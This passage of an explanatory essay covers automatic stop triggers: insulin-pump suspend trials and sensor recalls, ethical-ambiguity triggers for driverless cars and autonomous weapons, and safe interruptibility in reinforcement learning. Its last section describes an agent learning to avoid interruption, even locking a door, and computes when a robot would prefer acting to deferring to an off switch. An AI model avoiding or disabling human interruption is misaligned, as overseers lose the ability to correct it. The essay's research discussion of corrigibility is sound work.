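*The PILGRIM study* (2014) tested a predictive-suspend system built from Medtronic's pump and sensor, first on 100 virtual patients and then on 22 people aged 14 to 20. In the simulation, researchers pushed the virtual patients towards low glucose. Compared with no suspension, predictive suspend reduced hypoglycaemia by 26.7 percent and threshold suspend by 5.3 percent. The median time below 70 mg/dL was 58 minutes with predictive suspend and 101 with threshold suspend.

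The 22 volunteers exercised until the pump suspended insulin or their blood glucose reached the setting. Exercise lowered glucose far enough in 73 percent of them, and the system prevented hypoglycaemia in 80 percent of these successful experiments. On average, the pump stopped at a sensor reading of 92, and blood glucose then fell to a low of 77. The clinic test showed that the system could work, but without a comparison group it could not confirm the 26.7 percent. It also relied on exercise, which the FDA-accepted simulator did not model, so the simulation and the clinic test applied the rule to different causes of low glucose.

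The main evidence for threshold suspend is the ASPIRE In-Home trial. Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, randomly assigned 247 people aged 16 to 70 to use a pump and sensor with or without the feature for three months. All had experienced at least two episodes of low glucose at night during a two-week run-in. With the feature, night-time episodes were 31.8 percent less frequent, and a measure combining how low glucose fell and for how long was 37.5 percent lower. Glycated haemoglobin, a blood measure that reflects average glucose over the three months, was no worse.

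In the main long-term trial of a commercial predictive system, *Reduction in hypoglycemia with the predictive low-Glucose management system*, Abraham, Nicholas and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 154 children and adolescents to use the MiniMed 640G with or without predictive suspend for six months. Participants with predictive suspend spent 1.5 percent of the time with glucose below 63 mg/dL, compared with 2.6 percent for those without it, a difference of about 16 minutes a day.

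Buckingham and colleagues developed a different predictive algorithm, which ran on a bedside laptop in 42-night trials. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* reports that the algorithm cut the median of the measure combining depth and duration by 81 percent among the 45 adolescents and adults.

| Rule | Test | Participants | Reduction in hypoglycaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Simulation, *The PILGRIM study* | 100 virtual | 5.3% |
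| Threshold | Three months at home, Bergenstal and colleagues | 247 | 31.8% (night-time episodes) |
| Predictive | Simulation, *The PILGRIM study* | 100 virtual | 26.7% |
| Predictive | Six months at home, Abraham and colleagues | 154 | 42% (time below 63 mg/dL) |
| Predictive (Buckingham) | 42 nights at home | 45 | 81% (depth and duration) |

The simulation correctly predicted that both rules would help, but its estimates of how much were poor. The rows use different measures, so they can be compared only roughly. Even so, 5.3 percent would have been a discouraging forecast for a feature that later prevented nearly a third of night-time episodes. The most likely reason for the difference is that the simulated patients faced a deliberate challenge, while the people at home had ordinary nights, many presumably with slower falls in glucose that gave the pump more time. The simulation also made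 predictive suspend look five times as effective as threshold suspend, a ratio that remains untested because none of these trials compared the two rules directly.

The home trials also have a weakness: the sensor that triggered the pump also measured the result. If it read too high during a real low, the pump didn't suspend delivery and the trial recorded no episode. Severe episodes, in which a person has a seizure, falls into a coma or needs medical help, can be identified without the sensor. The ASPIRE trial had four, all in the group without the feature. If the feature made no difference, all four would still fall in that group about one time in 15. In one of the four, the sensor never read below 76, so a pump set to stop at 70 would have kept delivering insulin.

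*Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of the two rules, with 1,130 participants in total. Ten were randomised trials, which is strong evidence by the standards of research on safety triggers, but device makers funded five of the 11 studies and gave in-kind support to three more.

### After simple suspension

Newer pumps adjust the flow of insulin up as well as down, so suspension is now one end of a continuous range. Brown, Beck and colleagues (2020), in *Glycemic Outcomes of Use of CLC Versus PLGS in Type 1 Diabetes*, took 109 people who had used such a closed-loop system for six months and randomly moved about half of them to predictive suspend. Over the next three months, hypoglycaemia stayed about equally low in both groups, which suggests that predictive suspend already provided most of the protection against lows. The people who kept the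 closed loop spent more time in the target range, mainly because their glucose was less often high, which predictive suspend has no way to correct.

Recent trials therefore mostly test whole systems. A November 2026 release by Tandem Diabetes Care, whose pumps adjust insulin every five minutes based on predicted glucose, cites two trials published in 2025. In one, pregnant women with type 1 diabetes spent about three more hours a day in their target range than women on standard treatment. The other, in more than 300 people with type 2 diabetes, found low rates of hypoglycaemia and no ketoacidosis, the main danger of too little insulin. *The Impact of Insulin Pump Therapy on Glycemic Regulation*, a small 2026 study of children at one hospital, found that they spent an average of 2.5 to 3.2 percent of the time below range, under the recommended ceiling of 4 percent, and had no severe episodes.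 These results suggest that automatic control is safe in wider groups than the early trials covered, but they don't show how much the suspensions contributed.

### What a false trip costs

A pump that stops without cause is not in a safe state, because it delivers only fast-acting insulin and leaves the wearer with no reserve. Glucose rises, and the body starts to burn fat and produce acids called ketones. If this goes on for long enough, the blood becomes acidic, a condition called ketoacidosis that can kill.

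The two-hour limit keeps most false trips far from that point. False trips must be common, because the ASPIRE sensor readings differed from blood tests by 13.6 percent on average. A true level of 80 could easily read as 70. The pumps suspended insulin about twice a day per person. More than half of these suspensions lasted under five minutes, probably because people responded to the alarm and restarted the pump.

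The longer suspensions were the main test of automatic resumption. Bergenstal and colleagues examined 1,438 night-time suspensions that ran for the full two hours. When insulin resumed, the average glucose reading was 93 mg/dL and only 2.2 percent of readings were above 200, but two hours later 26 percent were. A sensor that read falsely low could have hidden high glucose, but participants also tested their urine for ketones every morning, which provided a check independent of the sensor. Those using the suspend feature had no detectable ketones in 94.8 percent of these tests, and nobody in the trial developed ketoacidosis.

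Predictive suspend had a similar drawback. In Buckingham's trials, participants over 14 woke with glucose above 180 after 27 percent of nights with the algorithm and 21 percent without it. For those aged 11 to 14, the figures were 42 and 32 percent. Neither ketones nor serious harm increased significantly, so more mornings with high glucose seems a reasonable trade-off for fewer night-time lows.

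A timer restarts the pump without checking that the cause of the suspension has gone, which would be unacceptable after an emergency stop on a factory machine. A third of the two-hour suspensions ended with the reading still below 70. But stopping for a false alarm and restarting during a real low both do more harm the longer they last. A fixed limit caps the harm from the first and gives a real low some hours to recover. The designer also has to decide how soon the pump may stop again. If a sensor sticks at 60 while the true level is 180, a pump that has to deliver insulin for four hours between two-hour suspensions withholds a third of the background flow, while one that can stop again at once withholds nearly all of it.

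### Lying on the sensor

Sleeping on a glucose sensor can make it read low. The pressure squeezes the tissue around the sensor, so less fresh fluid reaches it and the glucose there drops, while the level in the blood stays the same. The reading recovers when the sleeper rolls over. These false lows happen mostly at night, when suspension is most useful and the wearer is least able to notice a mistake.

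The speed of the drop can reveal a false low caused by pressure on the sensor. The ASPIRE trial's main analysis of night-time lows excluded episodes that followed a change of more than 5 mg/dL a minute, which the researchers considered physiologically implausible. A reading that falls from 110 to 60 mg/dL in five minutes changes at twice that rate. A pump could apply the same check, though gentle pressure can lower a reading slowly enough to pass it.

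Because of this exclusion, the 37.5 percent improvement applies to plausible lows and provides little information about false ones. The figures on what followed two-hour suspensions are better evidence about false lows, because they include suspensions regardless of cause.

### Three million sensors from one production line

Abbott (2025) announced a correction on 24 November covering about three million FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors in the United States. Some sensors gave glucose readings below the true level, a fault the company traced to one production line. Worldwide, it had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths potentially associated with the fault. Of these, 57 of the adverse events and none of the deaths occurred in the United States. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* put the total at 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026.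 FDA placed the recall in its most serious class.

The dangers the FDA describes come from people's own decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin because the reading is low. An automatic pump connected to such a sensor would also wrongly withhold insulin. The official totals don't separate cases in which a pump acted on the readings from cases in which the person did, so they aren't a count of false suspensions.

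A manufacturing fault of this kind is a common-cause failure that a second sensor from the same box would not reveal. It can also last much longer than pressure during sleep, which ends when the sleeper rolls over, because a Libre 3 Plus can stay in place for 15 days. A reading that is always 40 too low also never drops suspiciously fast. Abbott advised wearers to use a finger-prick blood test whenever the readings didn't match how they felt, but they can do this only while awake.

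In November 2026 a different false trip proved harmful without any error in the glucose reading. Certain Tandem Mobi pumps falsely reported that their tubing was blocked and stopped delivering insulin. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths as of 28 October. An earlier Tandem correction concerned false alerts of motor failure, which also stopped insulin delivery and led to four reported serious injuries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *3 medical device recalls to know*.

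Unlike a low-glucose suspension, the blockage response had no time limit, so insulin stayed off until the wearer acknowledged the alarm and resumed delivery. This is sensible when the blockage is real, because restarting the pump would deliver nothing and might hide the problem. But after a false alarm, a wearer who sleeps through it gets no insulin until they wake up and restart the pump. The pump could try a small dose after a few minutes and measure the pressure again.

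A sensor that measures something other than glucose would help with all of these faults. In August 2026, the FDA authorised the first wearable device that tracks both glucose and ketones (FDA, 2026). A low glucose reading with rising ketones would suggest that the wearer needs insulin or food, and that a long suspension is risky in either case. But both measurements come from one device, so a manufacturing fault or pressure on the skin could affect both.

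### Why bodies are easier to simulate than streets

The simulator's forecasts were rough but correct in direction, unlike those of Lewis's simulation. One reason is that the problem is small compared with simulating a driverless car, where the simulator has to include whatever might be in the road. A suspend rule uses one measurement, which changes over minutes, and has one action, whose effect on the body physiologists had studied for decades.

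The other reason is that low glucose is frequent enough to give developers a lot of feedback. In three months, 121 people with threshold suspend had more than 1,800 two-hour suspensions, while NEAR's engineers had a single aborted burn to learn from. Developers could see from real data that the simulated patients had too few lows, and they corrected the equations in 2013. They did the same for daily variation in 2017.

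*Diabetes Technology* nonetheless cautions that good results in simulation don't guarantee good results in people. It recommends using the simulator to try extreme situations, check that an algorithm is stable and discard poor designs. The trials support limiting it to this role. The simulator's equations also don't account for a patient waking to an alarm and eating. Bergenstal and colleagues did not know whether their participants had eaten during suspensions, so even the trial could not separate the pump's effect from that of food.

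The equipment caused the worst failures, and a better model of the body would not have predicted any of them. But engineers can easily add such faults to the simulator. They could make a virtual patient's sensor read 40 mg/dL too low for 15 days, or have the pump report a blockage at 2 a.m. with nobody responding, and count the hours without insulin. In the second test, they would see immediately that the pump never restarts.

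## What counts as an ethically ambiguous condition

The designers of an insulin pump may doubt a glucose reading, but they know that a true level of 40 mg/dL is dangerous and that the pump should withhold insulin. For other machines, the right action can be unclear even when the readings are perfect. Having the machine stop and ask a person seems natural, but its software must first compute that such a condition holds, because no sensor measures ambiguity.

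The word also covers several situations. Every available action may break a rule, or two actions may score nearly the same. The facts that would decide the matter may be uncertain. People may also disagree about the values involved, which is common. Menon and Alexander (2018) note in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* that many fields have no consensus on which machine behaviours are ethically appropriate. Each situation needs its own trigger, and each trigger will miss some cases.

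### Four conditions a machine could compute

**Every option breaks a rule.** Suppose a parked lorry blocks a driverless van's lane, and the van may not cross the solid line into the oncoming lane. The software can list the van's possible manoeuvres, delete those that break a rule, and fire the trigger if none remain. The list has to include only manoeuvres that continue the trip, because waiting behind the lorry is nearly always legal and would keep the trigger from firing.

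This trigger misses harmful actions that no rule forbids. When the Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it, its software found no conflict between rules. Menon and Alexander point out that a system based on duties needs a rule for every situation it may encounter. If no rule forbids an action, the system treats it as permitted.

A condition can count as ethically ambiguous when the two least harmful manoeuvres have nearly the same expected harm. The software can estimate expected harm by multiplying the probability of each bad outcome by its severity and adding the results, then fire the trigger if the two estimates differ by less than a set margin. The trigger should also require both manoeuvres to be fairly harmful, or the van will stop over trivial choices, such as which side of a puddle to pass.

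A trigger that fires only when the options' scores are close misses cases where one option scores clearly better but the score leaves out something important. Menon and Alexander discuss a driverless car that keeps closer to a small car on one side than to a truck on the other. Suppose this lowers the total risk from 10 units to 8 but raises the small car's share from 3 to 5 (invented figures). The trigger would not fire, but Menon and Alexander argue that moving risk from some people to others needs explicit justification, even when the total falls.

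**The deciding facts are uncertain.** Uncertainty about the facts does not by itself make the right action unclear. Suppose a van's software gives a 10 percent probability that a low, dark object in the road is a person. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking hard for nothing, the van should brake whenever the probability exceeds 0.1 percent, so it should clearly brake here. A trigger that fires whenever the probability is between, say, 5 and 95 percent would wrongly treat this case as ethically ambiguous.

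The action is in doubt only when the range of plausible probabilities includes the threshold, for example when the range is 0.05 to 0.2 percent and the threshold is 0.1 percent. The threshold also depends on how harmful a hard stop would be. If a lorry is following so closely that stopping would be 50 times as harmful, the threshold rises to 5 percent. The trigger therefore has to check whether better information would change the decision.

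Even this trigger fails if the software is wrong but registers no uncertainty. *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), a published round table, discusses a widely used computer vision system that Koopman's team tested. With slight visual noise added, the system failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests through long stretches of video, although a human viewer could see them plainly. Because it detected nothing, it had no uncertain detection to report. Koopman explains that such a system measures how closely an object resembles the people it has seen before. Adding a different kind of sensor would help. If a lidar finds a solid shape 1.7 metres tall where the camera finds nothing, the software can measure the disagreement.

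**People disagree about the values.** Measuring the road can't detect this disagreement, but an engineer could give the software several scoring rules and have the trigger fire when they lead to different actions. Menon and Alexander describe two policies that could serve as scoring rules. "Fairness in improvement" means aiming to reduce every risk by a similar amount, while "fairness in outcome" means reducing the largest risks first.

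Suppose the van exposes pedestrians to 8 units of risk and its passengers to 2. One way of driving changes these to 7 and 1, and another changes them to 5 and 2. A rule that favours equal improvement picks the first, because both groups gain 1 unit. A rule that favours equal outcomes picks the second, because it leaves a smaller gap between the groups. The choice isn't close under either rule, so the disagreement shows only when the two are compared.

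This is a form of voting, and it fails when the scoring rules share an assumption, just as comparing two sensors fails when they share a fault. If every rule assumes that the van passes cyclists at one metre, their scores will never differ over whether it should leave more room, even though cyclists might want it to. Opinion polls could add some missing views. The Moral Machine, an online experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected millions of people's preferences about whom a car should hit. The law professor William Widen, a member of the round table, objects that a poll does not settle what is right. A poll could still measure disagreement, but only about the situations its designers included.

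### Germany's rule for a blocked road

Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, in force since 2021, requires a car that drives itself within an approved area to put itself into a minimal risk condition if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. The car must then propose possible manoeuvres to its "technical supervisor", a person working remotely, and supply the data that person needs to decide whether to approve one.

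This works well for the van behind the parked lorry. The van stops, proposes to cross the solid line, and sends its camera images to the supervisor, who checks for oncoming traffic and approves. Under the law, a person decides how to resolve the conflict between rules, and the van is in little danger while it waits.

The car also checks the supervisor's instructions. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse it and stay in, or return to, a minimal risk condition. This guards against a supervisor who has misread the images, but only if the car has detected the people at risk.

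A trigger based on traffic law will fire often for things human drivers do without much thought, such as edging over a line to pass a delivery van. It won't fire when continuing is legal but dangerous, although other parts of section 1e require the car to stop when it reaches the limits of its abilities and to have a system for avoiding accidents.

That accident-avoidance system has to deal with harm that stopping can't prevent. Section 1e requires it to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable and the alternatives would damage different things the law protects, the system must weigh the importance of those things and give human life the highest priority. The van should therefore hit a parked car rather than a person. If every alternative endangers human life, the system must apply, in translation, "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

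The clause forbids the software to prefer a young person to an old one. It does not settle whether the software may consider the number of people at risk, for example by endangering one person to spare two. Germany's Ethics Commission on automated driving had been more explicit in 2017. It allowed that programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but rejected offsetting victims against one another. Koopman notes that it also prohibited sacrificing people who were not involved.

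Engineers can test part of this clause in simulation by running the same unavoidable collision twice, changing only the simulated person's age, and checking that the car does the same thing. But a car can treat people differently even if its code doesn't weigh traits like age. If its cameras detect 99 percent of people on foot and 95 percent of people in wheelchairs, it misses wheelchair users five times as often. Koopman warns of this danger for people who rarely appear in the training data. The paired test would therefore have to include simulated cameras.

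### A clock and a boundary for weapons

For weapons, the United States uses a trigger that is easier to compute. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires testing to give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing.

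A system can check the first two limits with a clock and a satellite position. The limits are only a substitute for the commander's intent, which is much harder to compute. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives an example in which the limits fail as a substitute. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

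At 20 kilometres per hour, each tank could be anywhere within 6.7 kilometres of its old position, an area of about 140 square kilometres. A drone still inside its permitted area and time would not stop, even though the formation the commander approved for attack no longer exists. A better trigger would measure how much the target has changed since a person approved the attack, for example by the number of vehicles still together or the time since the last confirmed sighting.

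The directive also requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that this does not require a human in the loop. A person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. So when the weapon requests input, the operator may not have been following the engagement. If the enemy has jammed the radio, the request can't get through and the weapon has to end the engagement, so an enemy who knows about the trigger can set it off deliberately.

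Ending an engagement can cause harm. The directive exempts some defensive systems, including supervised weapons that protect crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, from an extra review by senior officials. If such a weapon stops while intercepting a missile, the people on the ship are in greater danger than if it had continued.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, and a review every year, of the directive that sets these rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June and that the update was due by 3 September. No new text appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 wording is the latest available.

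The memorandum also requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. This removes one source of false trips, but also a check that doesn't depend on the people using the weapon.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a separate revision, approved in April 2026, to the US military's targeting doctrine. The revised doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but the official was describing current practice, which the directive does not require.

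### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to write such guidelines as software. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009), Arkin, Ulam and Duncan describe a component that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. They named it after the governor on a steam engine, which closes the throttle when the engine runs too fast.

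The governor first turns what the machine has perceived into logical statements, such as that a target is a combatant or that it stands near a protected building. It then checks the proposed attack against a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and a list of obligations from the mission's orders. The governor permits the attack only if it violates no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it.

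If an attack passes, the software searches combinations of weapons, aiming patterns and release positions. It discards those that are unlikely to achieve the military purpose or would harm civilians more than the target's importance justifies. It then picks the least harmful remaining combination, or withholds permission if none remain.

Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in a simulation of an armed, uncrewed aircraft. One scenario resembled an incident in Afghanistan in 2006, when American forces did not fire on a large group of suspected Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The simulated aircraft identified such a group as a legitimate target, but the governor blocked the attack because the group was in a cemetery. When a target was away from protected sites, the governor permitted an attack and chose a weapon and release position to limit the damage.

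The tests showed that the logic worked on cases its designers had written. They did not address the harder problem of whether the statements given to the governor are true. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge the major assumption that a machine will be able to distinguish targets accurately and estimate its own uncertainty. If the perception software labels mourners at a funeral as fighters and fails to recognise the cemetery, the governor will classify them as a lawful target and allow the attack. An engineer could show this by fault injection, changing the labels of simulated people and counting how many wrongful attacks the governor allows.

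The governor avoids much of the difficulty with ambiguity by defaulting to "do not fire" whenever permission is missing. That is a reasonable default for a weapon on the attack, although fighters who know the rule can shelter in cemeteries and strike later. The wider design also lets an operator override a veto after accepting responsibility. An autonomous car in Germany, by contrast, must refuse if its supervisor calls for a dangerous manoeuvre.

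### The robot that saved neither

Doing nothing is a much worse default for a robot whose job is to protect people. Winfield, Blum and Liu tested such a robot in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), using small wheeled robots on a tabletop arena with a "hole". Some of the robots served as proxy humans, which could avoid an obstacle right in front of them but had no information about the hole. Another robot, which could predict the consequences of actions, had to keep them out of the hole.

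About twice a second, the protecting robot simulated roughly 30 possible next actions and predicted how each would affect itself and the proxy human over the following ten seconds. If every action left the proxy equally safe, the robot chose one that kept itself safe. Otherwise it chose the action with the least bad outcome for the proxy, even at some risk to itself. It rescued a proxy by driving into its path, which made the proxy turn aside.

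With one proxy human in danger, this worked reliably. The researchers then sent two towards the hole at once. *Ethical trap: robot paralysed by choice of who to save*, a 2014 article in New Scientist, reports that in 14 of 33 trials the robot spent so long changing its decision that both fell in. In others it saved one, and in a few, both. With so few trials, the long-run failure rate could plausibly be from 27 to 59 percent.

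The robot had no rule to stop when a choice was hard. It failed because it made each decision without regard to the last one, while small shifts in position kept changing which proxy seemed better to help. Suppose it starts four seconds away from being able to save either proxy, and both will fall in after five. If it heads towards one for half a second and then returns to where it started, it loses a second. It can still save one proxy after doing this once, but not after doing it twice.

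Adding a little persistence to the robot's actions, rather than to its readings, would prevent most of this. The robot could keep its first choice unless the other proxy became easier to save by a clear margin, such as one second. The margin has to be small enough that the robot still switches when its first choice can no longer be saved.

The experiment is also evidence against stopping whenever two options score nearly the same. A robot with that trigger would have stood still at the start of each trial in which the proxies were equally at risk, and would probably have saved neither. If two options are equally good, picking one at random loses nothing. A near tie is a good reason to stop only when waiting does little harm and someone might know something relevant that the score omits.

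In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield later rewrote the choosing rule in a form they could verify with a model checker, a program that searches every state of a model for violations. Model checking can establish that a robot chooses according to its ranking of outcomes, but not that its predictions are accurate or that the ranking is good.

Vanderelst and Winfield's *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018) shows that changing how a robot ranks outcomes can turn it from helpful to harmful. One humanoid robot stood in for a person playing a guessing game, while a second predicted the result of each choice and helped the player win. Changing how the second robot valued the outcomes, but not its ability to predict them, turned it into a competitor that misled the player for its own gain, or an aggressor that just made the player lose. A stop trigger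 based on these values would change with them, so engineers should retest it after any change to the values.

### Whether stopping is neutral

One view is that a machine in an ambiguous condition should stop because it has no authority to decide. Only people can be held responsible for a choice between two harms. Stopping also tends to leave other choices available. A van that waits behind a stopped lorry can still cross the centre line a minute later, but it can't undo a collision. Always stopping is predictable too, so other people can plan around it.

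The opposing view is that stopping is an action like any other and can harm people. Two proxy humans fell into the hole while the robot hesitated. A medical machine that withholds treatment when its diagnosis is uncertain may leave a patient with no treatment. Menon and Alexander make this point about remote regions, where there may be no doctor or other human to take over when an autonomous system stops.

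Ordinary moral intuitions partly support both sides. In the trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pulls a switch that sends it towards one. Most people think it permissible or even obligatory to pull the switch, so they don't regard doing nothing as automatically innocent. But almost everyone condemns a doctor who kills one patient to save five others with the organs. According to Widen, the original philosophical problem was to explain this difference. An engineer would have trouble matching both judgments by assuming that inaction is always neutral or by only counting deaths.

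Menon and Alexander's account of when these decisions are made weakens the claim that a machine defers to people by stopping. A human driver in an emergency has a fraction of a second to choose, and others judge the choice with that in mind. Developers decide how a driverless car will react months earlier, without that time pressure, so the public may expect more of them. If a car stops in a fast lane whenever it is in doubt, its developers chose that in advance. The car has deferred to a person only if someone can answer before the options run out, and Waymo's confirmation requests showed that this can't be taken for granted.

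Designers can estimate whether it is worthwhile for the software to ask a remote person. Suppose that in the cases it flags, the software picks the worse option 10 percent of the time, a remote person picks it 2 percent of the time, and the worse option does 10 units more harm (all invented figures). Asking then prevents 0.8 units of harm on average. If waiting causes 0.05 units of harm a minute, as it might on a quiet street, an answer is worth waiting for up to 16 minutes. The limit is two minutes at 0.4 units a minute, as it might be on a faster road, and a few seconds at most when someone is about to fall into a hole.

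Stopping is often right. It usually is for a weapon about to attack or a van behind a parked lorry, because waiting does little harm and a person is likely to decide better. Both conditions have to be checked for each place the machine will work. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argue that a stop button comes too late, and have proposed an "ethical core" that would keep testing a system's decisions while it runs.

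### Rare dilemmas and ordinary uncertainty

Many engineers think this debate gives too much attention to dilemmas. Koopman calls the trolley problem a distraction from more pressing questions, such as who decides when a driverless car is ready for the road. The trolley problem assumes that the car detects its surroundings and predicts the effect of each action perfectly, which no car does.

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, argues that a car's knowledge is best understood as a set of possible situations, each with a probability. Situations with exactly two outcomes, killing one person or killing another, make up a tiny part of the set. The best action will usually be one that keeps the car as far as possible from every disaster, and if someone dies anyway, the car will at least have acted to prevent it.

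Kuipers adds that learner drivers are taught a better answer, which is to slow down before entering a narrow street where something might appear. Suppose a child steps out 12 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s². At 50 km/h, the car needs nearly 21 metres to stop and hits the child at about 40 km/h, unless it swerves towards somebody else. At 30 km/h, it stops in about 9 metres, so there is no dilemma. Slowing down adds less than five seconds to the drive along a 100-metre street.

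A useful trigger should therefore act before every option is bad. The software can compare the vehicle's stopping distance with the distance its sensors show to be clear, and slow the vehicle when the margin gets small. Both distances are measurable, and a false trip delays the vehicle by only a few seconds.

A trigger for true dilemmas would also have a severe problem with false trips. Suppose a driverless car meets one dilemma per billion kilometres and its trigger fires falsely once per 100,000 kilometres (again, invented figures). The car would make 10,000 false stops for each real one. If each stop in traffic carried a 1 in 500 chance of a collision, as in the earlier example of a stranded robotaxi, the false stops would cause 20 collisions for every dilemma the trigger detected.

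Ethical choices are common in driving, even though dramatic dilemmas are rare. A car that passes closer to a small car than to a truck puts more of the risk on the people in the small car, and it does this all day. If a fleet makes a million such passes a day and each adds a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone in the smaller vehicle, the passes will kill about one person every three years. No single pass is ambiguous enough to justify a stop, and a car that stopped at every one could not complete its journey. Menon and Alexander suggest that an explanation of a vehicle's ethical behaviour should arguably form part of its certification, which would let people examine these choices before the fleet is on the road.

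## Interrupting systems that learn, from the red button to AI agents

Software that learns from experience may change how it responds to interruption, unlike an insulin pump, which responds to a low reading the same way however many times it has stopped before. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought the most reward. If an interruption reduces its reward, the program can learn to avoid interruptions.

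Suppose a robot earns 6 points an hour for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 10 for fetching boxes from the yard (the figures are invented). It rains on half of all days, and on those days someone stops the robot outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. The yard then averages 5 points an hour. If the robot can't tell the weather from indoors, it learns to stay inside every day, although its owners only meant to keep it out of the rain. A more capable robot might instead learn to lock the yard door behind it, because it then always earns the full 10 points.

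### Learning as if nobody had interfered

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for learning methods that avoid this. They treat an interruption as a temporary override, in which a fixed action such as "go back indoors" replaces the robot's own choice. A robot is safely interruptible if, despite the overrides, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without them. It must not learn to seek interruptions either.

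Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, give different results. Both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After an action that earns reward r and leads to a new situation s′, each method moves its estimate for that action towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a), the reward plus the value of the best action available next.
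- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next.

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. This example sets it to 1 and assumes that stepping into the yard earns nothing by itself. Once outside, the robot can fetch boxes, worth 10, or go back, worth 0. On wet days someone makes it go back. Q-learning's target for stepping outside is always 10, because it uses the best next action whether or not the robot takes it. That is more than the 6 for sorting, so the Q-learning robot keeps going out. Sarsa's target is 10 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, which averages only 5, so the Sarsa robot stays in.

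The proof relies on this difference. Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it can learn the best behaviour while doing something else. Mathematicians had already shown that it converges even when many of its actions are random experiments, and an override is one more action the robot would not have chosen. Sarsa learns the value of what the robot actually does, including overrides. To fix this, Sarsa's target uses the action the robot would have chosen without the override, which restores the value of 10.

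The robot still needs enough uninterrupted trips to learn what fetching boxes is worth. The guarantee also covers only the behaviour the robot eventually converges to, so it could avoid the yard for years before then. *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning*, a notebook whose author has since marked it outdated, points out that interruptions can still influence an agent that meets the definition.

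The guarantee covers the robot only if the software records that someone made it go back. If someone cuts the power while the robot is fetching boxes, and the software records an hour of fetching that earned nothing, Q-learning will average in the zeros and give fetching a value of 5. Engineers can check for this error in simulation by training two copies, interrupting only one, and comparing what they learn.

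When several robots learn together, recording each robot's own interruptions correctly isn't enough. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) note that agents may also learn from one another's interruptions. If a stopped robot blocks an aisle, the robot behind it loses reward too, and may learn to avoid that aisle. If robots can detect one another's interruptions, the researchers propose leaving those experiences out of the learning.

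The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2016), which is concerned with the risks of advanced AI, welcomed Orseau and Armstrong's result as a new approach to corrigibility, the property of a system that cooperates when people correct it or shut it down. Safe interruptibility is a more modest property than corrigibility, because a robot that has only the former learns nothing from being rescued from the rain, even a hundred times, and will go out in the rain again.

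### Deferring to someone who may know better

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2016 with the off-switch game, in which the robot treats a person's decision to stop it as information. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, but it is uncertain how. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who always judges correctly allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so deferring to that person is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The robot therefore does best by leaving its off switch alone, even without a special reward for obedience.

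But if the person decides wrongly in a fraction e of cases, deferring is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e, or 7 − 13e. That is 4.4 when the person errs in 20 percent of cases, and it falls below the 1 point from acting when the error rate passes 6/13, about 46 percent. If the person's only mistake is to block some good actions, deferring remains better than acting until they block 86 percent of the good ones.

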